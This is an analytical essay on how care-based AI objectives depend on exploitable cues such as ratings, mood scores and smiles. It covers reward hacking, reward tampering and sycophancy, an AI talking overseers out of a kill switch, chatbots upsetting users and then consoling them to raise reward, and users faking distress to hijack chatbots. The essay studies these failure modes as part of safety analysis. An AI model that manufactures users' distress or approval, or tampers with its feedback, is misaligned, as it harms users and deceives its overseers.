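# Exploitable signals in care-based objectives for AI systems

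## What care-based objectives are and which signals they depend on

A care-based objective is a training goal or an instruction that makes an AI system act on signs of human distress, satisfaction or wellbeing. A chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings has a weak form of this objective. A companion app that softens its tone when a user writes that she is lonely also has one, as would the superintelligent "mothers" that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has urged AI companies to build since August 2025. Care-based objectives are attractive because they might avoid two problems with systems that do whatever people tell them. Such a system can do a lot of harm on request, and one much more intelligent than the people giving the orders may stop obeying them.

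Care-based objectives rely on signs of wellbeing because an AI system cannot observe wellbeing directly. The system receives a smile, a sad message or a rating from one to five, and any of these can occur without the happiness or misery it is supposed to indicate. Other people can fake these signs to steer the system, and the system can learn to cause them itself.

### How training by reward works

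Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. Developers set a goal, called an objective function, rather than listing the actions the system should take. The objective function scores each attempt, and that score is the reward. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives the textbook examples of points in an Atari game and wins at chess. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, using the score but not what the designers had in mind when they chose it.

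The difference between score and goal hardly matters in chess, where winning is both. A chatbot has no such built-in score, so developers rely on people's judgments. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers in a way that predicts which ones raters would pick. In the usual formula, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot.

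So the chatbot learns what a model of raters predicts they would approve of. Relying on this indirect signal leads to three kinds of failure: reward hacking, reward tampering and sycophancy. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a help-desk program rewarded for every closed ticket might close tickets without answering them. Reward tampering is reward hacking that interferes with the process that determines the reward, including the people who supply it. A program does this if it rewrites its own score file or wears users down until they give five stars. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it. These categories overlap. Flattery that wins one good rating is sycophancy and, where ratings are the reward, also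 reward hacking. If it slowly changes what a user is willing to approve of, it begins to resemble tampering.

### Cues and wellbeing

Wellbeing here means how well a person's life is going, as distinct from any sign of it. A cue is anything observable that the AI treats as evidence of wellbeing. Some cues are also displays, which a sender can produce at will, whether or not they are true. A typed "I'm desperate" is a display, but a tremor in the voice is a display only if the speaker can act well enough to fake it.

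A person's wellbeing influences a cue, such as their rating of a chat, and the cue determines the reward. Training raises the cue by whatever means the system finds, which helps the person only if those means work by improving their wellbeing. Doctors and parents also depend on cues, but they can usually compare several, check again a week later, or draw on their own experience of being ill or sad. A reward computed from a single rating at the end of a chat involves none of these checks.

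Even a sincere cue can be misleading. Gopnik passes on the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths's remark that social media already amount to a "paperclip apocalypse of attention". The phrase refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fable of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Social media algorithms maximise engagement, which is a real sign of what grips people. Gopnik would rather write her column than scroll, and scrolling makes her miserable, yet she finds it irresistible. Her clicks therefore reflect what holds her attention but are poor evidence of how she is faring. She asks how a computer could work out what people really want when they do not know themselves, a problem that better interpretation of clicks will not solve.

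### Who proposes care as a goal

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that companies give AI "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any other goal. He thinks trying to dominate such a system will fail. He bases his proposal on the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother.

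Hinton explained the mechanism in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He argued that a kill switch is useless because a much smarter AI could talk the person in charge out of using it. He said evolution solved the equivalent problem for babies by making mothers unable to bear the sound of crying, rewarding them for being nice to the baby, and making them genuinely care about it.

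A mother's aversion to her baby's crying, the reward she gets from being nice to the baby, and her genuine concern for it usually occur together, but in an AI someone has to build each one. The aversion is a response to a cue, and the reward also depends on a cue, because something has to detect niceness. Genuine concern would be directed at the baby's wellbeing itself, and nobody knows how to build that. The difference matters to Hinton's argument that an AI able to rewrite its code would keep its maternal instincts. He reasons that most mothers, if asked whether they would like crying to stop bothering them, would refuse for the baby's sake. That seems right for a mother who cares about the baby, but one who cared only about the noise would accept.

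In February 2026, Hinton told a committee of the Senate of Canada that developers should build maternal instincts into AI "if we can figure out how to do that", and that nobody knows whether it is possible. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes a slide from his talk in Toronto that spring, which said the AI should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". These are different targets, since an AI might roughly read happiness from a face, while realized potential would take years to show. In New York a few weeks later, he asked for "beings that care about us" and complained that hardly anyone was working on it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. By October, he was treating the point about self-modification as an open question. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate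 Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, relaying the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that he asked at a festival in Tenerife whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can change its own code.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to Hinton's original proposal within days. He called it a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which the architecture permits only actions that serve the objectives people have set, subject to guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists his guardrails: subservience to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules such as not running people over. The two men agree less than LeCun's reply suggests, because Hinton thinks permanent subservience will not work and proposes care as its replacement, while LeCun wants to hard-wire both.

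LeCun also observed that parental drives extend to other species. People and many other animals protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures, even ones they might otherwise eat. He mentioned this as a side effect of evolution's design, and it can be read as encouraging, since humans would be another species to an AI. But it also means that the drive responds to big eyes and helplessness wherever they occur, and cuckoos exploit this to get other birds to raise their chicks.

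Gopnik's "intelligence of care" is the skill by which parents, teachers and grandparents raise beings who share their values and can also revise or reject them. She contrasts it with the social contract, in which independent parties trade off their interests, whereas a carer extends her own interests to include the infant's. In Gopnik's version, though, the AI is the child. If autonomous machines ever arrive, she argues, people will have to care for them and help them form goals of their own. She is therefore not a supporter of Hinton's plan, but she gives a stricter account of good care, which aims to raise a person who can decide for herself and is much harder than producing a contented customer.

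The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that machines lack. TechCentral.ie took up this criticism in April 2026. If Thagard is right, a machine may never care as a mother does, but it can still respond to cues such as crying, so the problem of exploitable cues remains.

### The cues in use and who controls them

Current systems draw on a handful of cues. The person whose wellbeing is in question has sole control of none of them.

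| Cue | Who produces it | Who else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings: thumbs up or down, stars, a choice between two answers | The user, or a paid rater | The AI, by pleasing or pressing the rater; groups who agree to vote together |
| Messages: "I can't cope", "thanks, that helped" | Whoever is typing | The AI, through what it wrote earlier in the conversation |
| Faces and voices | The person on camera or on the line, partly at will | Anyone with software that generates faces or voices; the AI, by amusing or upsetting the person |
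| Mood scores: answers to a questionnaire, or a program's estimate from text or voice | The user answers; the developer writes the questions or the formula | The AI, by choosing the moment to ask |
| Crisis flags: automatic warnings of suicide or violence | The user supplies the words; the developer sets the threshold | Anyone who knows which words set it off |

Ratings and messages fully count as displays because a false one takes no more effort to produce than a true one. Most people find it harder to fake facial expressions and tone of voice live, but this difficulty offers no protection against generated video.

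Crisis flags depend as much on the developer's decisions as on the user's behavior. At the Canadian hearing, a senator raised the Tumbler Ridge shooting and an AI company's choice not to alert anyone about the person responsible. Hinton, who once worked at Google, guessed that thousands or tens of thousands of other users had equally alarming profiles. If 10,000 users looked equally dangerous and only one was, a company that reported them all would be wrong 9,999 times, even if nobody faked anything. Setting a higher threshold would still require the company to decide whose distress counts as a cue.

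### Three ways into a system

Developers can use a care-based objective as a training reward. Training then strengthens behaviour that earns high ratings or mood scores, or a high score from a reward model built from them, and this behaviour persists in conversations that nobody rates.

Care can also be part of a character the model is trained to have. The developer describes how a considerate assistant would behave and trains the model on examples of that behavior. A user's crying then affects what the model does next but brings it no reward during use. Hinton's proposed AI mother mostly fits this description, although it is rewarded for kindness during training.

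The simplest form is a rule that triggers an action, such as showing a helpline number or calling a member of staff if a message looks suicidal. LeCun's guardrails are similar but built in at a deeper level. Such a rule doesn't reward the AI for the cue, so it creates no pressure to provoke one, unless the developer also uses the same flag as a training signal. But anyone who learns the trigger can set it off, and a person in real trouble who wants to be left alone can avoid it.

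One product may use all of these together, which makes it hard to tell from outside why a chatbot has gone soft on somebody.

### Hijacking and manufacture

In hijacking, someone other than the AI uses false or exaggerated displays to steer what the AI does. Suppose an airline's chatbot is allowed to waive the change fee for passengers in distress. A man who wants to leave a day early for his holiday writes that his father is dying, and the chatbot waives the fee, as the airline would want if the story were true. This can happen even if the chatbot's training had no flaws.

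Manufacture occurs when an AI itself produces or provokes the cues that earn it reward. For example, a language-learning app might ask "How did that feel?" after each lesson and train on the answers. Learners feel good when they get everything right, so the app starts to favour exercises they can already do and to ask the question just after praising them. The scores rise but the learners' French doesn't improve, even though they answered honestly and did feel good for a moment. Critics made the same objection, on a larger scale, to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's early proposal to reward machines for human smiles.

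The two problems call for different repairs. A designer can counter hijacking by checking the sender, asking for evidence or penalizing false displays. These measures don't help with the language app, because its learners are sincere. Its designer has to change what earns the reward or how the system may pursue it. The two problems can also make each other worse. If a chatbot earns reward whenever a user stops complaining, giving in is the quickest way to earn it, and each time the chatbot gives in, the user learns that complaining works.

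## Why an AI rewarded for human reactions may produce them itself

### The dispute over smiles

In a short 2001 article on superintelligent machines, Hibbard proposed that developers first build fairly simple programs that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these programs had learned into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever a machine had just done and human unhappiness discouraged it. He hoped this would give the machines an unconditional love for all humans.

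The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the article as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. A neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class as a smiling person. A superintelligence that took its values from that network might tile the galaxy with smiling faces the size of molecules.

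In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that outperforms any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. He added that he had moved on from the 2001 design. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page from the same year, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's story contradicts itself because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a human face.

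Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that Hibbard had confused two tasks. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program only has to compare their pixels. Deciding which of them counts as a smile is much harder, and examples cannot settle it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, none of which marks it as a positive case. Suppose the training set contains three smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels perfectly, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smileys, because the training set contains none. How the machine generalises determines which rule it adopts, and that may not be the rule people want.

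His second argument is simpler and more damaging to care-based objectives. He grants that a machine's concept of a smile could match Hibbard's in every case. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies of it. Better smile recognition would not prevent this, because the face really would be smiling.

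Richard Loosemore sided with Hibbard and extended the complaint to a family of scenarios, including one in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that any machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. In the scenario, its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from such a failure. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care, which means treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks no coherent intelligence could hold it.

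This argument has a gap, because an AI can know that its reasoning is fallible without its objective giving any weight to what its programmers want. An AI that expects a dopamine drip to produce smiles may well be right. It can learn from the programmers' protest that they don't want the drip, but this changes its plans only if its objective already gives weight to what they want.

Loosemore suggests checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's motives with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this and objected that an AI trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check before it acts would rewire anybody before checking. That's a fair question, but the two men have different designs in mind. A rule against acting without permission would block the rewiring,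 as long as the AI obeys it, but a reward for the programmers' approval would not, because approval is then another cue the AI can produce itself.

### What survives now that models can tell the difference

Current models that accept images can easily distinguish a drawn smiley from a photograph of a smiling person, and they can explain why only the photograph suggests that somebody is happy. Hibbard's forecast about recognition has therefore come true, even without a superintelligence. The crudest reading of Yudkowsky's example, in which a machine mistakes a smiley for a happy human, is now much less convincing. Loosemore was also right to doubt that intelligent machines would be rigid logic engines, since language models use a great deal of context to interpret instructions.

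But what a model knows is separate from what it is rewarded for. A chatbot may understand that a customer is smiling out of politeness while the program that scores it counts every smile. What the chatbot knows about politeness can even help it find easy ways to get smiles. This is the part of Yudkowsky's distinction that matters for present systems. The same problem arises with the permanent smile, where nothing is misclassified.

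Neither argument establishes that a system trained on smiles would end up pursuing smiles. It might instead learn a loose set of habits, such as telling a joke whenever a person is near, without ever forming a plan to produce smiles. The smile scenarios show that the reward does not rule out such a plan, but they do not show how likely it is.

Hibbard conceded the main point in later work. His first revision, from 2004, replaced the fixed recogniser with two learning processes. One would keep learning what human happiness looks like, rewarded by the agreement of the people it currently recognised, and the other would learn how to behave, rewarded by human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. His example is outlandish, but the revision does use people's agreement as a cue, and an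 AI can influence agreement as well as smiles.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) wrote that his 2001 proposal might lead AI systems to alter humans to make them express more happiness. An illustration shows an AI that earns reward by helping a man with his work, then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps. Hibbard's solution uses two programs. The first observes people without acting and learns a detailed model of each of them. The second, which does act, predicts a possible future and uses the model of each person *as that person is now* to score it between 0 and 1. The AI gains nothing by altering people, because the scores come from models of them before the alteration.

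In Hibbard's notation, the vulnerable design uses u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)), the value that person d, living in future z′, puts on her own life there. The repaired design uses u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′)), the value the same person puts on that future from the present moment, m. A woman who would be blissful after brain surgery might value that future at 1 in the first formula and close to 0 in the second. The repair depends on an extremely accurate model of every person. The acting program also supplies the visualisation through which the simulated people explore the future, so it could still win their votes with an inaccurate or flattering presentation.

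### Tracing the paths from action to reward

It is hard to tell from the example of galaxies full of smileys which assumption causes the failure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a more exact tool, the causal influence diagram. A square stands for a decision by the AI, a diamond for the reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what information the AI has when it decides.

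These diagrams help to identify instrumental goals, which are things an AI has reason to bring about because they increase its reward. The AI must be able to cause the thing, and the thing must in turn raise the reward, so it must lie on an unbroken chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. Lying on such a chain doesn't prove that something is an instrumental goal, because an arrow marks a possible influence that could turn out to be nil.

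For a companion chatbot whose reward is a mood score, the simplest diagram is a single line:

**message → mood → cue → reward**

The user's mood and the cue both lie on the chain, so the chatbot may have an instrumental goal to influence either. The designers wanted it to influence mood, but the chain is the same whether the chatbot improves the user's mood by helping her find a job or by telling her that her former boss was a fool. A realistic diagram also needs an arrow directly from message to cue, because the chatbot can change her answer without changing her mood, for example by hinting that a low score would get it into trouble.

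In this diagram, the user's wellbeing can influence the reward only if it affects her mood before her mood is measured. Suppose that she loses two friendships because of long evenings with the chatbot, and that she notices a year after the last score. No arrow leads from the lost friendships to any reward. The one-sided test is conclusive in this case, and it shows that the mood reward gives the chatbot no instrumental goal to protect those friendships.

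Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a reward, from tampering with its input. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. A chatbot that times its question to catch a passing good mood also tampers with the input, if the timing breaks the relationship between score and mood that the designers relied on. Feedback tampering is a form of tampering with the reward function. An AI can do this by influencing the people whose feedback trains the function.

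Their toy example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a square where a user corrects it. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between minus one and plus one. The best policy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both rewards to plus one and collect everything. In a chatbot, the rater whose choices train the reward model corresponds to the user's square, and flattery that gradually shifts a rater's tastes corresponds to the switches.

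The paper's closest example to a real case is a hypothesis that Everitt and colleagues take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They offer no evidence for it, but conclude that if it is true, and if the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, then present-day systems already tamper with their rewards.

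### When influence counts as manipulation

A system with a care-based objective is supposed to influence people, so earning reward by changing a user's mood is not by itself a problem. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed definitions of manipulation from philosophy and computer science and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. These four criteria can be applied to a chatbot that upsets a user with a remark about her ex-husband and then comforts her.

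The chatbot has an incentive to follow a cruel remark with kindness if doing so increased its reward during training. That is possible when the reward depends on the user's mood, but Carroll and colleagues warn against inferring incentives from the reward alone. A language model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and internet text, so one instance of cruelty followed by kindness is weak evidence that a mood reward caused it.

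On one definition, a behaviour is intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. This leaves open whether the system has a mind. To investigate whether a chatbot upsets people intentionally, its developers could change the consequences by retraining it on simulated users who leave after the first unkind word. If it stopped upsetting people, the original behaviour would look like a strategy. If it carried on, imitation or accident would be a better explanation.

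Whether influence is covert depends on what the user understands. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. The woman in the example has agreed to let the app try to cheer her up, but she doesn't know that it first brings her down, and her consent doesn't cover that.

Harm is the hardest to establish because it needs a comparison. Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But nobody observed how her mood would have changed without the chatbot. Some researchers try to estimate how people would have changed in the system's absence. Others treat beliefs and moods as a "delicate state" that the system should have no incentive to alter.

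That last approach might suit a news feed, but a care-based system cannot adopt it without giving up its purpose. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with a program that orders maths exercises, because its whole point is to influence what students believe. Designers of a care-based system therefore have to decide which ways of improving a mood are acceptable, and a mood score contains no information about that.

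The length of time over which a system maximises reward also matters. A recommender cannot addict someone with one video, but it might with a hundred. Similarly, making someone miserable first seems useful only if the reward also covers their mood afterwards.

### Paying for better moods

Some designs reward the AI for the mood a user reaches (a level reward), and others for the change in the user's mood (an improvement reward). Improvement rewards are appealing because a service shouldn't get credit for attracting people who are already cheerful, and one that helps a desperate person become merely unhappy has done something worthwhile.

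Suppose a user's mood is 60 on a scale of 100, honest help can raise it to 80, and the chatbot takes four readings after the first. With honest help, the readings are 60, 80, 80, 80, 80. If the chatbot repeatedly upsets and consoles her, they are 60, 30, 80, 30, 80. Four plausible rules score these two sequences very differently.

| What the developer pays for | Honest help | Upset and console |
|---|---|---|
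| Rises only | 20 | 100 |
| Every change, with falls counted as negative | 20 | 20 |
| The final level | 80 | 80 |
| The average level over the four readings | 80 | 55 |

If only rises count, the chatbot earns 50 points each time it brings her back from 30 to 80. Doing this twice earns 100 points, five times the reward for honest help. A sensible developer might choose this rule because ignoring falls can look humane, since a chatbot shouldn't lose points when a user's dog dies.

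The problem here is a badly chosen reward, not reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. Her mood actually reached 80, the readings were accurate, and the program calculated the reward exactly as written. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against tampering don't solve the problem of choosing a good reward. The case would count as feedback tampering under the broader definition that Carroll and colleagues quote, which covers manipulating a user into giving feedback that raises the reward without benefiting her.

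If the reward counts falls as well as rises, the chatbot gains nothing by upsetting the user. The changes in the second course are −30, +50, −50 and +50, which add up to 20, the same total as in the first course. Rewarding the final level also treats the two courses alike, at 80 each. But the user spent half of the second course at 30, and neither rule lowers the chatbot's reward for that. If upsetting her also kept her talking, and the developer gave even a small reward for time in the app, the chatbot would get more reward by upsetting her. Of these four rules, only rewarding the average level gives honest help the higher reward.

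### Why the changes cancel

The cancellation is an instance of a general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help a system learn faster. Shaping can go wrong in the same way as rewarding rises. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

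Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For the cyclist, the potential might be higher the closer it is to the goal. Each time the system moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ equal to 1, F is simply the change in potential. As Klassen's slides set out the theorem, any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and the reverse. The proof is short. If Q(s, a) is the total reward that the system can expect after taking action a in state s, the extra rewards change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). They lower the value of every action available in that state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

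Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form may lead to worse policies, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Without discounting, the condition means that the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero, which is how lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce it. A user who goes from 80 to 30 and back to 80 has completed a loop. Rewarding signed changes gives −50 + 50 = 0 for this loop, while rewarding only rises gives 50.

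If the potential is the user's mood, the sum over a conversation simplifies in the same way. Each intermediate reading is added once and subtracted once, leaving the last reading minus the first. Both courses in the table therefore give a total of 80 − 60 = 20.

But in shaping, the cyclist has a separate reward for reaching the goal, and the extra rewards are only hints. A chatbot with only an improvement reward has no separate reward, so its entire incentive is the 20 points left after the cancellation, which depend on the final reading.

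Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that such a leftover can break the guarantee when learning is split into episodes that end. In one of his examples, a system can finish in one of two states. The first earns a true reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of zero and no discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the system learns to prefer the state with no true reward. In the same way, a system could learn to prefer an empty conversation that leaves a user elated over an honest one that helps her but leaves her subdued.

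His remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. In the mood example, the total is then 0 − 60 = −60 whatever the chatbot does. The guarantee holds, but only because the improvement reward no longer gives the chatbot any reason to improve anything. A designer who wants the reward to motivate help has to keep basing it on the final reading, which gives the chatbot a reason to raise that reading by any means it can.

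### What the count leaves out

Most people use a companion app in separate sessions, and the program that computes the reward may take a new first reading each time. Suppose a user's mood rises from 60 to 80 in her first session. It falls to 30 before each of the next four, and each time the chatbot brings it back to 80. The rewards are 20, 50, 50, 50 and 50, a total of 220. If a second user's mood also rises from 60 to 80 in the first session but then stays at 80, the chatbot's total reward is 20.

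The chatbot earned eleven times as much from the user who kept relapsing as from the one who didn't, even though the program counted falls in mood as well as rises within each session. It missed the relapsing user's four falls of 50 points because they happened between sessions. If the program had used each session's closing mood as the next session's opening mood, those falls would have subtracted 200 points and reduced the total from 220 to 20.

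Grześ explains that the starting potential is usually harmless because it does not depend on anything the system does during the episode. That holds for a single session, but across several sessions with the same person, her opening mood may depend a good deal on what the chatbot did last time. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each session doesn't help. Each of the five sessions' totals becomes the negative of its opening mood, and these add up to −180 for the user who relapses and −380 for the one who stays well, so relapse still scores 200 points higher.

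This can matter even if the chatbot doesn't cause the relapses. If training treats each session separately, the chatbot gets no reward for making a user miserable before the next one. But the developers may still compare several versions of the chatbot and keep the one with the highest total reward. A version whose comfort wears off by the next morning would then beat one whose users recover. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of selection as a possible route to long-term manipulation in recommender systems, because repeated retraining and tuning can favour strategies that no single round of training optimised for.

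Users who leave create a similar gap. If eight users have a mood score of 80 and two have a score of 20, the average is 68. If the two unhappy users delete the app, the average rises to 80, though nobody feels any better. A chatbot rewarded for the average can therefore gain by being slow or tactless with people it can't easily cheer up. Rewarding the average change in mood, with declines counted as negative, has the same problem. If five users improve by 10 and five decline by 30, the average change is −10, but if the five who declined quit before the next questionnaire, it becomes +10.

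Hibbard avoids this in his later design by averaging over a fixed list of people. Anyone who has died by the time of judging stays on the list with a value of zero. If we apply this rule to the ten users and treat leaving like dying, the average after the two unhappy users leave is 640 ÷ 10 = 64, which is lower than the original 68. The rule therefore rewards the chatbot for keeping those two users, but it might also reward it for stopping a user from leaving when leaving would be good for her.

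### Sympathy as a reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about how to make advanced AI safe, argues that human sympathy has the same weak points. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards. One group, which he calls "sympathy reward", makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire seems happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. He attributes it to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though the details are still hypothetical. Much of his argument about incentives would hold for any learner with this kind of reward, whatever mechanism produces it.

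Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, because another creature's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to situations that have something in common. For example, a person can like feta and dislike tofu, even though they look alike. If he is right, developers who want an AI to have sympathy will have to build it in, and the details of what they build will matter.

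Sympathy reward makes people want to relieve others' suffering, but it also makes them want not to notice it. The reward tracks how another person seems to be doing, so anything that makes the suffering less apparent brings relief. Byrnes lists several ways people do this, the simplest of which is to look away. They can also stop seeing the sufferer as a person, come to regard him as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever look at a suffering friend than that they look away. Part of his explanation is a separate reward for winning others' approval, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. He also mentions love, and the way anxiety pulls attention back to its cause.

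Human brains have another defence against looking away. Somebody who sees a large spider and shuts her eyes does not feel safe, because the belief that a spider is nearby is itself unpleasant. Byrnes thinks sympathy works the same way, so a friend's misery still hurts when the friend is in another city. But if a program computes its reward from camera images or the text of messages, the penalty ends when the sad images or messages stop, even if the person is still miserable.

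A chatbot that loses points for every sign of distress could therefore raise its score by changing the subject whenever a user mentions her divorce. It could also answer sad messages so dully that she stops sending them, or never ask how she is. In the diagram, each of these tactics follows the direct path from message to cue and leaves her mood unchanged or makes it worse.

Sympathy reward can also encourage unwelcome intervention. Byrnes observes that it gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, to end a struggle in which the friend finds meaning, or, historically, to approve of lobotomies. Most people feel little temptation to do such things, and he thinks their wish for approval restrains them. If a developer copied only the sympathy into an AI, it would lack that restraint. Copying the wish for approval as well would add a new cue and an incentive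 to win approval by flattery.

Finally, sympathy gives people an incentive to exploit it. Byrnes adds that they don't need to fake distress, because someone who stands to gain from another's sympathy has a reason to become truly upset, and real distress is more convincing than an act.

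## When a display of need can be believed: models from signalling theory

Parent birds, like chatbots, have to cope with exaggerated pleas. A parent cannot see how hungry a begging chick is, and a well-fed chick would also take the next worm. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, studies when a receiver can rely on a display even though the sender might benefit from a false one. Biologists call signalling honest when displays of need track real need because faking brings the sender no net benefit. The term does not refer to intentions, so a chick can be honest in this sense without knowing it.

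### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The standard model is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1991. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water to another soldier. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, use a version in which costs and benefits are added together.

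A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can send a signal that does it some harm, or stay silent and avoid that harm. The parent then keeps a resource, such as food, or hands it over. The resource helps any child, but a needy one more. Parent and child are related, so each counts part of the other's gains and losses as its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
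|---|---|---|
| a | What the resource is worth to a needy child | 0.8 |
| b | What it is worth to a healthy child | 0.3 |
| d | What giving it away costs the parent | 0.2 |
| k | Relatedness: the weight each puts on the other's gains and losses | 0.5 |
| c | What the signal costs the child | varies |
| p | The share of children who are needy | varies |

Honest signalling requires a parent who wants to help needy children and only them. Helping a needy child is worth ka to the parent and costs d, so ka must exceed d. Helping a healthy child is worth kb, which must be less than d. Together these give

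kb < d < ka

or 0.15 < 0.2 < 0.4 in the example.

The child's side gives a second condition. Suppose the parent helps exactly those who signal. A needy child that signals gains a, pays c, and also loses kd, because it counts part of the parent's loss. It signals if c is no more than a − kd. A healthy child makes the same calculation with b in place of a, and stays silent if c is at least b − kd. So

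b − kd ≤ c ≤ a − kd

With the example's numbers, kd is 0.1 and the signal must cost between 0.2 and 0.7. If it cost only 0.1, a healthy child would gain a net 0.1 by begging. At 0.8, even a needy child would do better not to beg. The signal costs every child the same, so it separates them only because the resource is worth more to needy children. This is a formal version of the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's 1975 proposal that signals are reliable because they are costly.

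The child's concern for its parent also helps to keep it honest. A sender who is indifferent to the giver, such as a stranger, ignores the giver's loss, so the term kd drops out of its calculation. To deter this sender from begging when healthy, the signal must have a cost of at least b, here 0.3, which is higher than the cost needed to deter a relative.

### When asking is free

If signals cost nothing and the parent responds to them, a healthy child gains 0.2 by begging. Every child therefore begs, and the parent learns nothing from it. All the parent has left to go on is p. Giving to a child picked at random is worth

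k[pa + (1 − p)b] − d = 0.25p − 0.05

to the parent, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.2. If a quarter of children are needy, the parent helps everyone, and three out of four gifts go to children it would have refused had it known their state. If the share is 15 per cent, it helps nobody, and the needy go without something worth 0.8 to them. Free displays thus lead to exploitation or to neglect of the truly needy, and a small change in p can turn one into the other.

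Game theorists call each of these outcomes a pooling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour if the other does not, and it is called pooling because needy and healthy children behave alike.

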